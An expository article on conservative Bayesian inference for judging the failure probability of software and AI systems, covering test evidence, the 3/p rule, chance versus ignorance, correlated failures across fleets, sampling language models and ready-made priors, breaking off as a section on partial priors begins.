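# Failure probability as ignorance: conservative Bayesian reliability claims for AI systems

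## Deterministic systems, test evidence and failure rates

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a statistical method from reliability engineering for judging how reliable a system is from a record of tests and limited other knowledge. The assessor states a few things about the system that are defensible before the tests, adds the test record, and works out the least favourable conclusion that the two together permit. Researchers developed CBI for conventional safety-critical software, such as nuclear protection systems. They have since extended it to autonomous vehicles and looked for evidence about machine-learning classifiers that it could use.

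That conclusion concerns a probability of failure. The term is easy to understand for a light bulb, because filaments burn out at unpredictable moments. Software does not wear out, and a program either handles a given input correctly or it doesn't, so it is not obvious at first what its probability of failure would mean.

### Where the probability comes from

A system is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a program that has failed once on some input will therefore fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Real programs can seem nondeterministic because a failure may depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing, but those conditions can count as part of the input. It remains uncertain when an input that triggers a failure will next occur.

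A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly. The failure region is the set of inputs on which a given system fails. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system receives in use. In the invented example below, a program reads the colour of a traffic light from a photograph, and only six photographs are possible.

| Photograph | Program's output | Share of demands, town A | Share of demands, town B |
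|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, clear day | correct | 0.500 | 0.40 |
| Green light, clear day | correct | 0.300 | 0.25 |
| Amber light, clear day | correct | 0.150 | 0.15 |
| Red light, rain | correct | 0.040 | 0.10 |
| Green light, low sun | wrong | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| Red light behind a branch | wrong | 0.001 | 0.04 |

The failure region holds the last two photographs. In town A they make up 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01 of all demands, so the failure probability, X, is 1%. In town B, X is 10% for the same program with the same failure region. The same effect occurs in practice. Littlewood remarks that operating systems differ greatly in reliability from one site to another. The number of failing inputs is also a poor guide to X, since a program that misread only the amber light would have a smaller failure region but would fail fifteen times as often in town A.

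In general, X is the sum of the probabilities that the operational profile gives to the inputs in the failure region. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition for the probability that a classifier mislabels its next input, with an integral in place of the sum when the inputs are continuous. An ordinary accuracy score therefore does not measure X unless the test inputs follow the operational profile. A test set with one copy of each photograph would give two errors in six, a failure rate of 33%, which is true of neither town. Zhao and colleagues note that developers normally balance their training data across categories so that the model does well on each, and such data do not follow the profile.

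An assessor who had the whole table could compute X without any tests. For a real image classifier, the table is far too long to write out, and nobody knows which rows are marked "wrong". The assessor is therefore uncertain about both which input will arrive next (aleatory uncertainty) and which inputs are in the failure region (epistemic uncertainty), and has to estimate X from tests.

### From test results to beliefs about X

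If every test demand is drawn independently from the operational profile, each one fails with probability X, regardless of earlier results. This is a Bernoulli process. Butler and Finelli reach the same model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by considering how software fails. They reason that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but its environment supplies inputs at random, so its errors also occur at random.

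The model requires X to stay constant and the outcome of one demand not to influence the next. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, add that the testers must detect every failure without false alarms, and that future inputs must have the same distribution as the recorded ones. In practice these conditions hold only approximately. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, treat each mile driven by an autonomous vehicle as one trial. They concede that the assumption may not hold on the road, but defend it as close enough for many purposes.

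Now let the testers run n demands and see k failures. If X had the particular value x, the probability of that exact record would be x for each failure and 1 − x for each success, all multiplied together:

x^k (1 − x)^(n−k)

Read as a function of x, with the record held fixed, this is the likelihood. It measures how well each candidate value of X accounts for what happened. (If the testers kept only the count of failures and not their order, a further factor for the number of possible orders appears, but it is the same for every x and makes no difference to what follows.)

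Bayesian inference combines the likelihood with a prior, the probability distribution that the assessor gives to X before seeing the tests. The result is the posterior, the distribution of X afterwards. A case with two candidates shows the mechanism. Say the assessor is sure that X is either 0.01 or 0.001 and gives each a probability of one half. The program then passes 300 demands without failure. With k = 0 the likelihoods are:

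- for X = 0.01: 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049
- for X = 0.001: 0.999^300 ≈ 0.741

Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by its prior probability, then divides by the total so that the two results add up to one. With equal priors and no failures in 300 demands, the lower failure probability, 0.001, gets a posterior probability of 0.741 / (0.741 + 0.049), or about 94%. If one of the 300 demands had failed, the likelihoods would have been 0.01 × 0.99^299 and 0.001 × 0.999^299, and the lower value's posterior probability would have been only 60%.

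When the candidates for X include every value from 0 to 1, the sums become integrals, and Zhao and colleagues use this form for vehicles. The posterior probability that X is at most some bound p is the integral of the likelihood, weighted by the prior, from 0 to p, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1. The prior appears in both the numerator and the denominator and does not cancel.

### Two things that "95% confidence" can mean

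Reliability claims usually come with a confidence figure, and the same words cover two quite different statements.

The classical confidence statement describes how likely programs are to pass the test. In the example, a program with an X of 0.01 had a 4.9% chance of completing 300 demands without failure, and a program with a higher X had a smaller chance. The testers can therefore claim 95% confidence that X is below 0.01, meaning that a program with an X of 0.01 or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. The calculation uses no prior and does not give a probability for X.

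The Bayesian statement gives the probability that the program's X is below 0.01, given the prior and the test result. With even prior odds, that probability was 94%, but it was close to the classical 95% only because of the prior. Suppose a company builds 1,000 programs, of which 100 have an X of 0.001 and 900 have an X of 0.01, and tests each on 300 demands. About 74 of the better programs and 44 of the worse ones pass. Only about 63% of the programs that pass have an X below 0.01, although the classical 95% applies to all of them. If 900 programs had the lower X and 100 the higher, the figure would be above 99%.

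Zhao and colleagues say that the classical and Bayesian notions of confidence have "radically different meanings", and that people base decisions on both. The two are easy to confuse. Ladkin and Littlewood, in a paper written to correct bad statistical habits among engineers, explain a 95% confidence level as a more than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the required property. This is a Bayesian claim, so it needs a prior. A uniform prior, which treats every value of X between 0 and 1 as equally likely, would very nearly justify it. After n failure-free demands, this prior gives a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^(n+1) that X is at most p, which is practically the same as the classical figure. But an assessor with a uniform prior starts out believing that the software is as likely as not to fail on more than half of its demands, which would be an odd belief about a program that has reached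 its final tests.

### The 3/p rule

How many failure-free demands does a given claim need? For 95% classical confidence in a bound p, a system whose failure probability is exactly p must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides shows that n has to be at least about 3/p, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p. For a bound of 0.01, this gives 300 demands, and the exact answer is 299. For 99% confidence, the logarithm of 0.01, about −4.6, replaces −3.0, and the rule becomes 4.6/p. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate both versions, for demands and for hours of continuous operation.

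Engineers can run enough tests to support modest reliability claims. Littlewood gives about 4,600 failure-free demands for 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a thousand, and 46,000 for one in ten thousand. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. But n grows in proportion to 1/p, so a bound ten times lower requires ten times as many demands, and some systems need bounds that are lower by many orders of magnitude.

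### Why testing alone runs out

Some civil aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for one copy of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that, in the absence of other information, a system that has run for n hours without failure has about an even chance of running for another n. For only an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the test would therefore take a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, it would still last more than a century. Butler and Finelli use a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and find that a single copy would run for over a million years on average before its first failure.

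Littlewood and Strigini (1993) based an argument about certification on this in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. The aviation requirement prompted the paper, which also examined other ways to support the same claim: extrapolating from the falling failure rate of successive versions, modelling redundant designs, and appealing to good engineering practice. Each had its own limit as the target became stricter. Combining them helped, but for some real applications the combined claim still fell short of the target, often by several orders of magnitude.

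The finding concerns only what anyone can show about a particular system before it goes into service. A system may still be that reliable, and Littlewood points to recent civil aircraft whose service records later bore out the claims made for them. The paper also set no fixed limit on what can be claimed, although people have often cited it for limits of 10^−4 or 10^−5. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject that reading and say the limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it, and how much confidence the claim requires.

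The limit depends partly on the speed of testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month in service, but can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing to show that it meets their one-in-a-billion target. A flight controller receives around ten inputs a second, and that rate cannot be reduced. Computers have become much faster since, and Littlewood and Strigini accept in their later paper that simulation now allows very long tests. But even a billion simulated hours are weak evidence if the simulated environment is wrong or if the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was correct, misses one kind of failure.

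Bloomfield and Rushby explain how aircraft nevertheless get certified. Engineers examine the system's design and construction until they have justified confidence that it contains few faults or none, and a feasible amount of testing then adds to that confidence. In Bayesian terms, the examination supplies a strong prior. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if engineers are 95% confident beforehand that the system has no faults, n failure-free hours of testing support a prediction of about 10n more. Without that prior, the same tests support only even odds of another n failure-free hours.

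### The extra difficulty with machine learning

Machine learning removes much of that second source of confidence. A neural network learns to distinguish a red light from a green one by training on examples, without anyone writing down the rules. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that its inner workings are too opaque to be understood in the way conventional assurance requires, and they regard current proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative. In their vehicle study, Zhao and colleagues likewise write that engineers lack the ability to prove such designs correct, despite intense research.

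The assessment therefore depends more on testing, and the 3/p rule still requires as many failure-free tests as before. If a classifier labels 10,000 test images without error, and the images came from its operational profile, we can have 95% classical confidence that its failure probability is no more than three in ten thousand. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so by the same rule, showing that a vehicle matches them requires nearly 300 million miles without one. A very small change to an image that a classifier labels correctly can also produce one that it gets wrong, so success on one input is weak evidence about nearby inputs.

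Some prior knowledge is still available when a system uses machine learning. A car whose perception relies on machine learning can carry a simpler safety subsystem, such as one that brings it to a safe stop. Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers could build this subsystem without machine learning and verify it by conventional methods. This helps most when the subsystem needs little information about the road, but often it needs more. For example, a subsystem meant to prevent collisions must locate other vehicles, which Bloomfield and Rushby concede is difficult without machine learning.

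## What the failure probability of a deterministic system means

When an assessor gives a program a failure probability of one in ten thousand, the number could describe the program, the inputs it will meet, or the limits of the assessor's knowledge. Engineers have argued about this since the 1970s. Some reject the number as meaningless or unusable. Bev Littlewood and his co-workers take it to describe chance in the arrival of inputs, and treat ignorance about the program separately. One could also hold that the number expresses only ignorance. People who disagree on this can often do the same arithmetic, but they differ on how inspecting a program affects its failure probability. The distinction between chance and ignorance also affects what to expect when thousands of machines run the same program.

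### The objection from systematic failure

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to treating software like a mechanical part, whose failure rate engineers can predict from how such parts wear out. They tell mechanical engineers who want a number for a software component's reliability that it is either 1 or 0.

Taken alone, that answer ignores the inputs. A town considering the traffic-light program would still want to know how often photographs that the program misreads turn up. Daniels and Tudor have a better argument. Statistical testing treats each run as a trial with the same chance of failure, and they deny that most software fits this description, because most software has memory. Their example is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter on every run. The counter can't go above 65,535, so it eventually returns to zero and the program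 gives a wrong output. Someone who had watched 65,535 correct runs would be very confident in the program, but the next run would be certain to fail.

In this example, 65,535 runs without failure give 95% classical confidence, by the 3/p rule, that the program fails on no more than about 4.6 runs in 100,000. If the program kept running and failed only when the counter returned to zero, it would fail once in every 65,536 runs, or about 1.5 times in 100,000, so the statistical claim would be true over the long run. But the claim would not help anyone who needs the next run to succeed, because the counter returns to zero on that run.

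A changing environment can have the same effect. Suppose a program mishandles 29 February and starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without failure, and it fails the next day. Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up the hours of many copies, which treats a million copies running for an hour each as equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. But a million copies that all ran on one afternoon in 2019 would not have tested how the program handles 29 February.

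Jensen (2015) raised a related objection, based on experience with military systems, in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. Littlewood had written on a mailing list that probability was the only candidate for a quantitative calculus of uncertainty. Jensen replied that the literature contains others, that software failures in combat are irregular, interdependent and chaotic, and that a model which treats them as random loses too much.

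Standards bodies have not agreed either. The committee behind DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, warned that developing software to a given assurance level does not give it a failure rate. It also declined to recommend methods that predict reliability from measures of the development process, because it had no confidence in their results.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, is harder to interpret. As quoted by Ladkin and Littlewood, it defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily under stated conditions and for a stated time. Software safety integrity is the part of this that relates to dangerous systematic failures of the software, so on this wording systematic failures do contribute to a probability. Yet the standard does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's reliability, which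 Ladkin and Littlewood find odd. Developers instead follow recommended methods for each safety integrity level, a band of permitted failure probabilities. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues complain that the standard gives no guidance on how much evidence would justify a particular confidence that a system's failure probability lies within its band.

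The objection about memory can be answered for some programs, such as the reactor protection systems Ladkin and Littlewood describe, which return to the same initial state after every demand. All the readings such a system takes during one demand can count as a single long input, and nothing carries over to the next demand.

This works badly for a program that runs for months. They imagine a client with records of about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. One input would be everything the operating system received between startup and shutdown, and the same sequence would hardly ever recur. They cannot see how anyone could show that future sequences will follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant failure probability may be a fair assumption for a simple safety interlock with no memory. The two sides disagree less about the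 mathematics than about how many real programs it fits.

Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on how developers build and verify the software. They cite nearly 30 years in which no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed under DO-178B, the previous edition of the aircraft guidance, failed to implement its requirements correctly. This impressive record is itself statistical evidence. It covers many programs and a great deal of flying, and it supports the conclusion that the next program built in the same way will probably be safe too. In the message to which Jensen replied, Littlewood quantified such a record, using airline accident statistics to infer a rate of roughly one failure in 100 million hours for the critical computer systems on aircraft such as the Airbus A320.

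### Chance in the inputs, ignorance about X

Bishop and colleagues recall that thirty years earlier, some software experts were hard to persuade that probability applied to programs at all. They reply that a "systematic" failure recurs only when its exact circumstances recur, and nobody knows when that will happen.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call aleatory uncertainty "uncertainty in the world" and epistemic uncertainty "uncertainty about the world". They illustrate the difference with a coin. Even if we know that a coin is fair, we cannot predict the next toss, and studying earlier tosses will not help. If the coin may be biased, we are also uncertain about its probability of heads. This second uncertainty shrinks as we record more tosses.

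For a program, X corresponds to the coin's probability of heads. Littlewood and Rushby interpret it as a frequency, the proportion of failures in a hypothetical endless sequence of demands, each selected independently. The assessor does not know this proportion and has beliefs about it, which form a second layer of probability on top of the first. To get one figure for the next demand, Bishop and colleagues average X over those beliefs:

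P(next demand fails) = ∫ x f(x) dx = E(X)

Here f is the density of the assessor's distribution for X, and E(X) is its mean. The mean doesn't show how much of the failure probability comes from each layer. For example, one assessor may be certain that X is 10⁻⁴, while another may think it 90% likely that the program never fails and 10% likely that X is 10⁻³. Both give the next demand a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, but only the second can learn anything about X from testing.

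The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor shows why the second layer needs its own number. The software that shuts the reactor down was originally required to have an X no worse than 10⁻⁴. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the plant's safety case then found that 10⁻³ would be sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted that figure.

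Bishop and colleagues say that it remained unclear how confident the assessors were in 10⁻³, or how confident they needed to be. If "sufficiently confident" meant 99%, somebody still had to decide how to treat the other 1%. A 1% chance that the software failed on one demand in ten would add 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ to the mean failure probability, which is as large as the claimed figure.

The boundary between the layers is less clear for programs than for coins. Bishop and colleagues include in the aleatory layer our uncertainty about both which inputs will cause a failure and when those inputs will arrive. Only the arrival of the inputs resembles a coin toss, because the inputs on which a finished program fails are already fixed.

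Littlewood and Rushby face a similar difficulty with a backup program so simple that it might be perfect, meaning that it would never fail however long it ran. They want a probability that the program is imperfect, but a finished program is either perfect or not. To make this a matter of chance, they treat the program as a random selection from all possible programs, where the problem and the development process determine how likely each one is. They admit that this probability is harder to interpret as a frequency. The random selection also seems to add nothing to the statement that the assessor does not know whether the program is perfect.

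### Probability as ignorance throughout

If the failure region is already fixed, the next input may be too. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, describe a robot hand that throws a die in a closed room. Anyone who recorded the die's height, orientation, speed and spin at release, and the movement of the air around it, could calculate which face would land up, so the throw is a game of chance only for people who lack those measurements.

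Ladkin and colleagues want to show that statistics can apply to deterministic processes. Their example also suggests that all probability is ignorance, though they do not claim this. The next photograph to reach the traffic-light program depends on the weather, the traffic and the growth of a tree. For someone who knew all of these and the program, the probability of failure on the next demand would be 0 or 1.

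Ignorance can remain even when we know both the program and the input. A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic program that returns the same number whenever it gets the same input. Ladkin and colleagues note that its output is still unpredictable in practice, because working it out without running the program takes too long. The output of a large neural network is often hard to predict for the same reason. Engineers may have all its parameters and still need to run it to find out how it labels an image, and then somebody has to judge whether the label is right.

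Singpurwalla (1995), in *The failure rate of software*, argued that it generally makes no mathematical sense to talk about the failure rate of a piece of software, and that even where it does, the rate is personal and exists only in the engineer's mind. This seems to leave a gap in the theory, because the likelihood x^k (1 − x)^(n−k) refers to an unknown failure probability x, and someone who doesn't believe such a probability exists appears to have no justification for using the likelihood.

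Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, closed the gap in the 1930s with a theorem about degrees of belief. The theorem starts from a judgement called exchangeability. An assessor judges a series of demands exchangeable if the probability of any particular record depends only on the number of failures, not on when they occur. For three demands with one failure, the assessor would give the same probability to a failure on the first, second or third. This judgement concerns what the assessor expects to observe and does not refer to a failure rate.

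De Finetti proved that if the assessor would make the same judgement about a series of any length, there is exactly one distribution F, on the numbers from 0 to 1, for which

P(a particular record with k failures in n demands) = ∫ x^k (1 − x)^(n−k) dF(x)

The right-hand side is the Bayesian model, with F as the prior. It describes demands that fail independently with probability x, averaged over an uncertain x. F is also the assessor's distribution for the long-run proportion of failures. So an assessor who starts with only opinions about sequences of successes and failures has to reason exactly as if there were an unknown X. De Finetti himself thought no objective probabilities existed.

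The assessor treats demands as exchangeable but not independent, which is why the assessor can learn from tests. If an assessor gives 90% probability to X = 10⁻⁶ and 10% to X = 10⁻³, the probability that the first demand fails is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³, or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. If it does fail, the larger value of X becomes very likely, and the probability that the second demand fails rises almost tenfold, to 9.9 × 10⁻⁴. The demands are still exchangeable, so a failure followed by a success is exactly as probable as a success followed by a failure.

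The condition about series of any length is necessary. Ladkin, in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, compares testing to drawing balls from an urn. Drawing a ball without returning it changes the proportions in the urn. With one black and one white ball, the two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but two black balls can never appear. No average over independent draws gives this result. A test that used each of the six traffic-light photographs once would have the same structure. An assessor who knew the total number of errors could work out the sixth result from the first five.

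Exchangeability also helps explain the disagreement with Daniels and Tudor. Someone who knows about the 16-bit counter thinks the order of the runs matters, so they cannot use de Finetti's theorem. Someone who doesn't know about the counter may judge the runs exchangeable, reason consistently, and still be badly wrong about the next one. The theorem gives the consequences of that judgement but does not show whether it is justified, so assessors still have to look for dependence between successive tests.

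Jensen also remarked that there are ways to handle uncertainty other than probability. Bement, Booker and colleagues, in *Testing the Untestable*, list several, including fuzzy logic, belief functions, and upper and lower probabilities, before arguing for ordinary probability. One of their arguments concerns betting. An assessor who pays 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the program fails, and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, will lose 20 pence whatever happens. Betting odds that follow the rules of probability cannot lead to a certain loss. They concede that people often break the axioms behind another of their arguments, but they regard the rules as a standard for how people should reason. These arguments don't determine which probabilities an assessor should hold. Conservative Bayesian inference keeps the rules and lets the assessor leave much of the prior unspecified.

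Singpurwalla later allowed for a quantity outside the engineer's mind. In *Reliability and Risk* (2006) he writes that reliability is "a chance not a probability", and that probability is personal and describes our uncertainty about that chance. This is close to the position of Littlewood and Rushby. X can also have a factual meaning without a theory of chance. A program will meet a finite number of demands during its life and fail on a definite fraction of them. If the number is large, an assessor can treat X as that fraction and be right or wrong about it.

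### What an inspection changes

Suppose engineers analyse the code of a program for which the assessor holds the beliefs above, 90% for an X of 10⁻⁶ and 10% for 10⁻³. The analysis would reveal the fault behind the larger value four times out of five, and it never raises a false alarm. It finds nothing. By Bayes' rule the probability of the larger value falls from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

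and the mean of X falls from about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. Nobody has changed a line of the program, and it will meet the same inputs as before.

For Littlewood and Rushby, X has stayed the same and the assessor has learned something about it. On the view that probability only expresses ignorance, the program's failure probability has itself fallen by a factor of more than four, because it only ever summarized what the assessor knew. Bement and colleagues build this view into their notation by writing the probability of an event E as P_τ(E; H), where H is everything the assessor knows at time τ. When H changes, the probability may change too.

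The choice of wording matters when, for example, a regulator forbids the program to run unless its failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the rule applies to the mean, the analysis makes an unacceptable program acceptable. If it applies to X itself, the analysis doesn't change whether the program is acceptable, but makes it more likely that it is. The assessor cannot expect an analysis to lower the mean on average. In this example, the analysis has an 8% chance of finding the fault, which would raise the mean to 10⁻³, and a 92% chance of lowering the mean. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel exactly. A developer could therefore abuse a rule about the mean, by ordering analyses until the mean was low enough, only if they hid the analyses that found something.

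More knowledge can also reduce the aleatory part. Littlewood and Rushby call that part irreducible, but Littlewood, in the mailing-list message, allowed that we may be able to reduce it, though never eliminate it. A car warned about a branch in front of the next traffic light has a different chance of failing on its next demand than a car that gets no warning. Bement and colleagues define aleatory uncertainty as the variation that remains after we have exhausted every source of information. What counts as aleatory therefore depends on what information is available.

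### One program in many machines

The two layers give the same answer as a single number for one demand, but not for many. The next table uses the assessor's beliefs before the inspection to give the probability that the program completes a series of demands without failure. The middle column averages the probability of success over the two possible values of X. The right-hand column uses only the mean of X, as if X were known to be 1.009 × 10⁻⁴.

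| Number of demands | 90% belief in X = 10⁻⁶, 10% in X = 10⁻³ | X treated as known to be 1.009 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.904 |
| 10,000 | 0.891 | 0.365 |
| 100,000 | 0.814 | 0.00004 |

For 1,000 demands, the middle figure is 0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1000 + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻³)^1000, which is about 0.899 + 0.037. Using the mean is pessimistic here because it treats X as known, which makes the thousandth demand as likely to fail as the first. In fact, each success is evidence that X is low. After 1,000 successes, the probability that X is 10⁻³ has fallen from 10% to 3.9%.

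Suppose 1,000 cars run the program, and each meets its own 1,000 demands, drawn independently from the operational profile. Compare them with 1,000 cars that each carry a mechanical part with an independent 10% chance of being defective. A defective part fails with probability 10⁻³ on each demand, and a sound one with probability 10⁻⁶. The risk to any one car is the same from the part as from the program, but the two fleets behave very differently.

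| Cars with at least one failure, out of 1,000 | Separate mechanical parts | Copies of one program |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected | 64 | 64 |
| Likely result | between about 49 and 79 | about 1 (90% chance) or about 632 (10% chance) |
| Chance that more than half the cars fail | practically zero | 10% |
| Chance that no car fails | practically zero | 33% |

Random variation among the mechanical parts averages out, so an insurer could plan for about 64 failures. But every copy of the program has the same failure region, so either all the cars have the serious fault or none does. Adding cars to the fleet does not reduce the 10% chance of a very bad result. An assessor who reported only the mean would lead the operator to expect 64 failures, a number that will almost certainly not occur.

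The one advantage of identical copies is that a test of one car is a test of them all. If the fleet completed its million demands without failure, the assessor could practically rule out the larger value of X for every copy. A clean record for one mechanical part would be no evidence of whether the part in the next car was defective. The million demands would be weaker evidence if the cars had not met their inputs independently. For example, the leap-year fault would affect every copy on the same day, however many cars had driven safely the day before.

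Engineers cannot solve this problem by installing a second copy as a backup, because both copies will fail on the same input. Aircraft makers and others sometimes use two separately written programs instead. Littlewood and Rushby warn that two programs that each fail once in a thousand demands do not make a pair that fails once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, and if one program fails on a demand, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

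Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem for a complex program A with a simple backup B that might be perfect. The pair fails only if both programs fail, so it never fails if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst case, that B fails whenever A does. If the probability that A fails on a demand and the probability that B is imperfect are both known, the probability that the pair fails on a demand is at most their product.

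The difficulty returns if the assessor is unsure of those two probabilities. Suppose that both programs rest on the same specification and the assessor is 90% sure that it is sound. If it is sound, A fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and B is imperfect with probability 10⁻³. If it isn't, the probabilities are 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. Multiplying the two averages gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the probabilities within each case and then averaging gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than eight times as high, because an unsound specification raises both probabilities.

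Assessors seldom know how far their doubts overlap. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, calculate what assessors can claim without knowing this. In one example, the assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 100,000 demands and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1%. This guarantees only that the pair's average failure probability is at most about 0.05, because the two 5% doubts might coincide, and in that case the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a pair that always fails.

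### Systems that choose their outputs at random

The discussion so far assumes that a program either always fails on a given input or always handles it correctly. A language model may not. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually makes a random choice among them. The same question may therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong answer another.

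The definition of X needs only a small change to cover this. Let q(d) be the probability that the operational profile gives to input d, and let r(d) be the probability that the system fails when it receives d. Then

X = Σ q(d) r(d)

For a deterministic program, r(d) is 1 inside the failure region and 0 outside it, and the sum reduces to the earlier definition. For a model that samples its outputs, r(d) can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Inputs then no longer divide cleanly into those that always fail and those that never do, and even someone who knew the model and the next question could give only a probability of failure.

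Whether this is a new kind of chance depends on where the random choices come from. In ordinary software they come from a pseudo-random number generator, which Ladkin and colleagues class as deterministic. If we count the generator's seed (its starting value) as part of the input, the same question and seed should always produce the same answer, and r is again 0 or 1. In real systems, a faulty processor or a badly timed interaction between components can still produce a different result.

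Random sampling changes how failures are distributed, but it does not remove the ignorance about X, because nobody knows r(d) for most questions. All copies of the model have the same r(d), so doubt about X is still common to the whole fleet. Suppose two models each have an X of 0.01, but one always fails on 1% of questions and never on the rest, while the other fails 1% of the time on every question. If a million users ask the same question, the first model gives a wrong answer to all of them or none, while the second gives a wrong answer to about 10,000. After a wrong answer, asking the first model again never helps, whereas asking the second again gives another wrong answer only 1% of the time.

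Testers who ask the same question several times need to know which kind of model they have. Suppose they draw 100 questions from the operational profile and ask each one ten times. The model that can fail at random on any question would pass all 1,000 runs only about four times in 100,000. The model that always fails on certain questions would pass them all 37% of the time, because repeating a question gives the same result. For that model, the 1,000 runs provide no more evidence than 100 would.

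## Stating the prior knowledge that evidence supports

A complete prior assigns a probability to every range of values of X between 0 and 1. Engineers who have reviewed a reactor's shutdown software might be able to defend saying that its X is probably below one in a thousand, but they would have no evidence about how likely X is to lie between two and three in a million. Anyone who fits a smooth curve to the engineers' statement also assigns a probability to that narrow range, perhaps without noticing.

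Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, doubt that such a curve exists even in the assessor's mind. They lean towards the view that an assessor holds only a few limited beliefs, but leave the question to philosophy and psychology.

The invented detail does little harm when a test produces many failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 demands fail. The likelihood is then about 300 times as high at X = 0.05 as at X = 0.03, and about 1,000 times as high as at X = 0.08, so assessors with quite different priors will reach similar conclusions. If none of the 1,000 demands fail, the likelihood is 0.999 for an X of 10⁻⁶, 0.990 for 10⁻⁵ and 0.905 for 10⁻⁴, so the relative probabilities of these values stay almost the same as in the prior. Safety assessors usually see few failures or none. In their vehicle study, Zhao and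 colleagues warn that the unjustified parts of a complete prior can then lead to dangerously unsound conclusions.

### Ready-made priors

Regulators increasingly expect Bayesian methods. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, compare two editions of American guidance on nuclear risk assessment. The 2009 edition accepted classical statistical methods for estimating parameters, but the 2017 edition no longer mentions those methods. An engineer who is expected to use Bayesian methods but has little prior evidence may choose a ready-made prior.

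The two usual choices belong to the Beta family, whose densities are proportional to

x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1)

If an assessor starts with a Beta(a, b) prior and sees k failures in n demands, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). So a and b work like counts of failures and successes already seen. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), amounts to one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), amounts to half of each, and its density rises steeply towards both 0 and 1.

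| Belief before any test | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| X is at most 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| X is at most 0.01 | 1% | 6.4% |
| X is above 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| X is at least 0.99 | 1% | 6.4% |
| X is exactly 0 | 0% | 0% |

The uniform prior treats equal intervals of X equally, so it makes X ten times as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.001 and 0.01. An assessor who knew nothing about the order of magnitude of X would have no reason to think so. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior whether the assessor works with X, its square root or the odds of failure, but that prior still implies a 6.4% chance that the system fails on at least 99 demands in 100.

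Neither prior uses any evidence about the system, so an assessor would give a reactor's shutdown software and a student's first program the same prior. Both priors also give zero probability to X = 0, so no amount of testing could persuade the assessor that a program is fault-free. An assessor could choose other values of a and b to match a real belief, but one or two beliefs would then determine the whole distribution. According to the 2018 study, the choice of a Beta or any other family is hard to justify. A later section measures how much these choices change the result.

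### Confidence that the developers met their target

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a partial prior. The most common one is a single statement,

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ

where ε is the engineering goal and θ is the probability, before operational testing, that the developers achieved it. Infinitely many distributions satisfy the statement, and the assessor does not have to choose among them.

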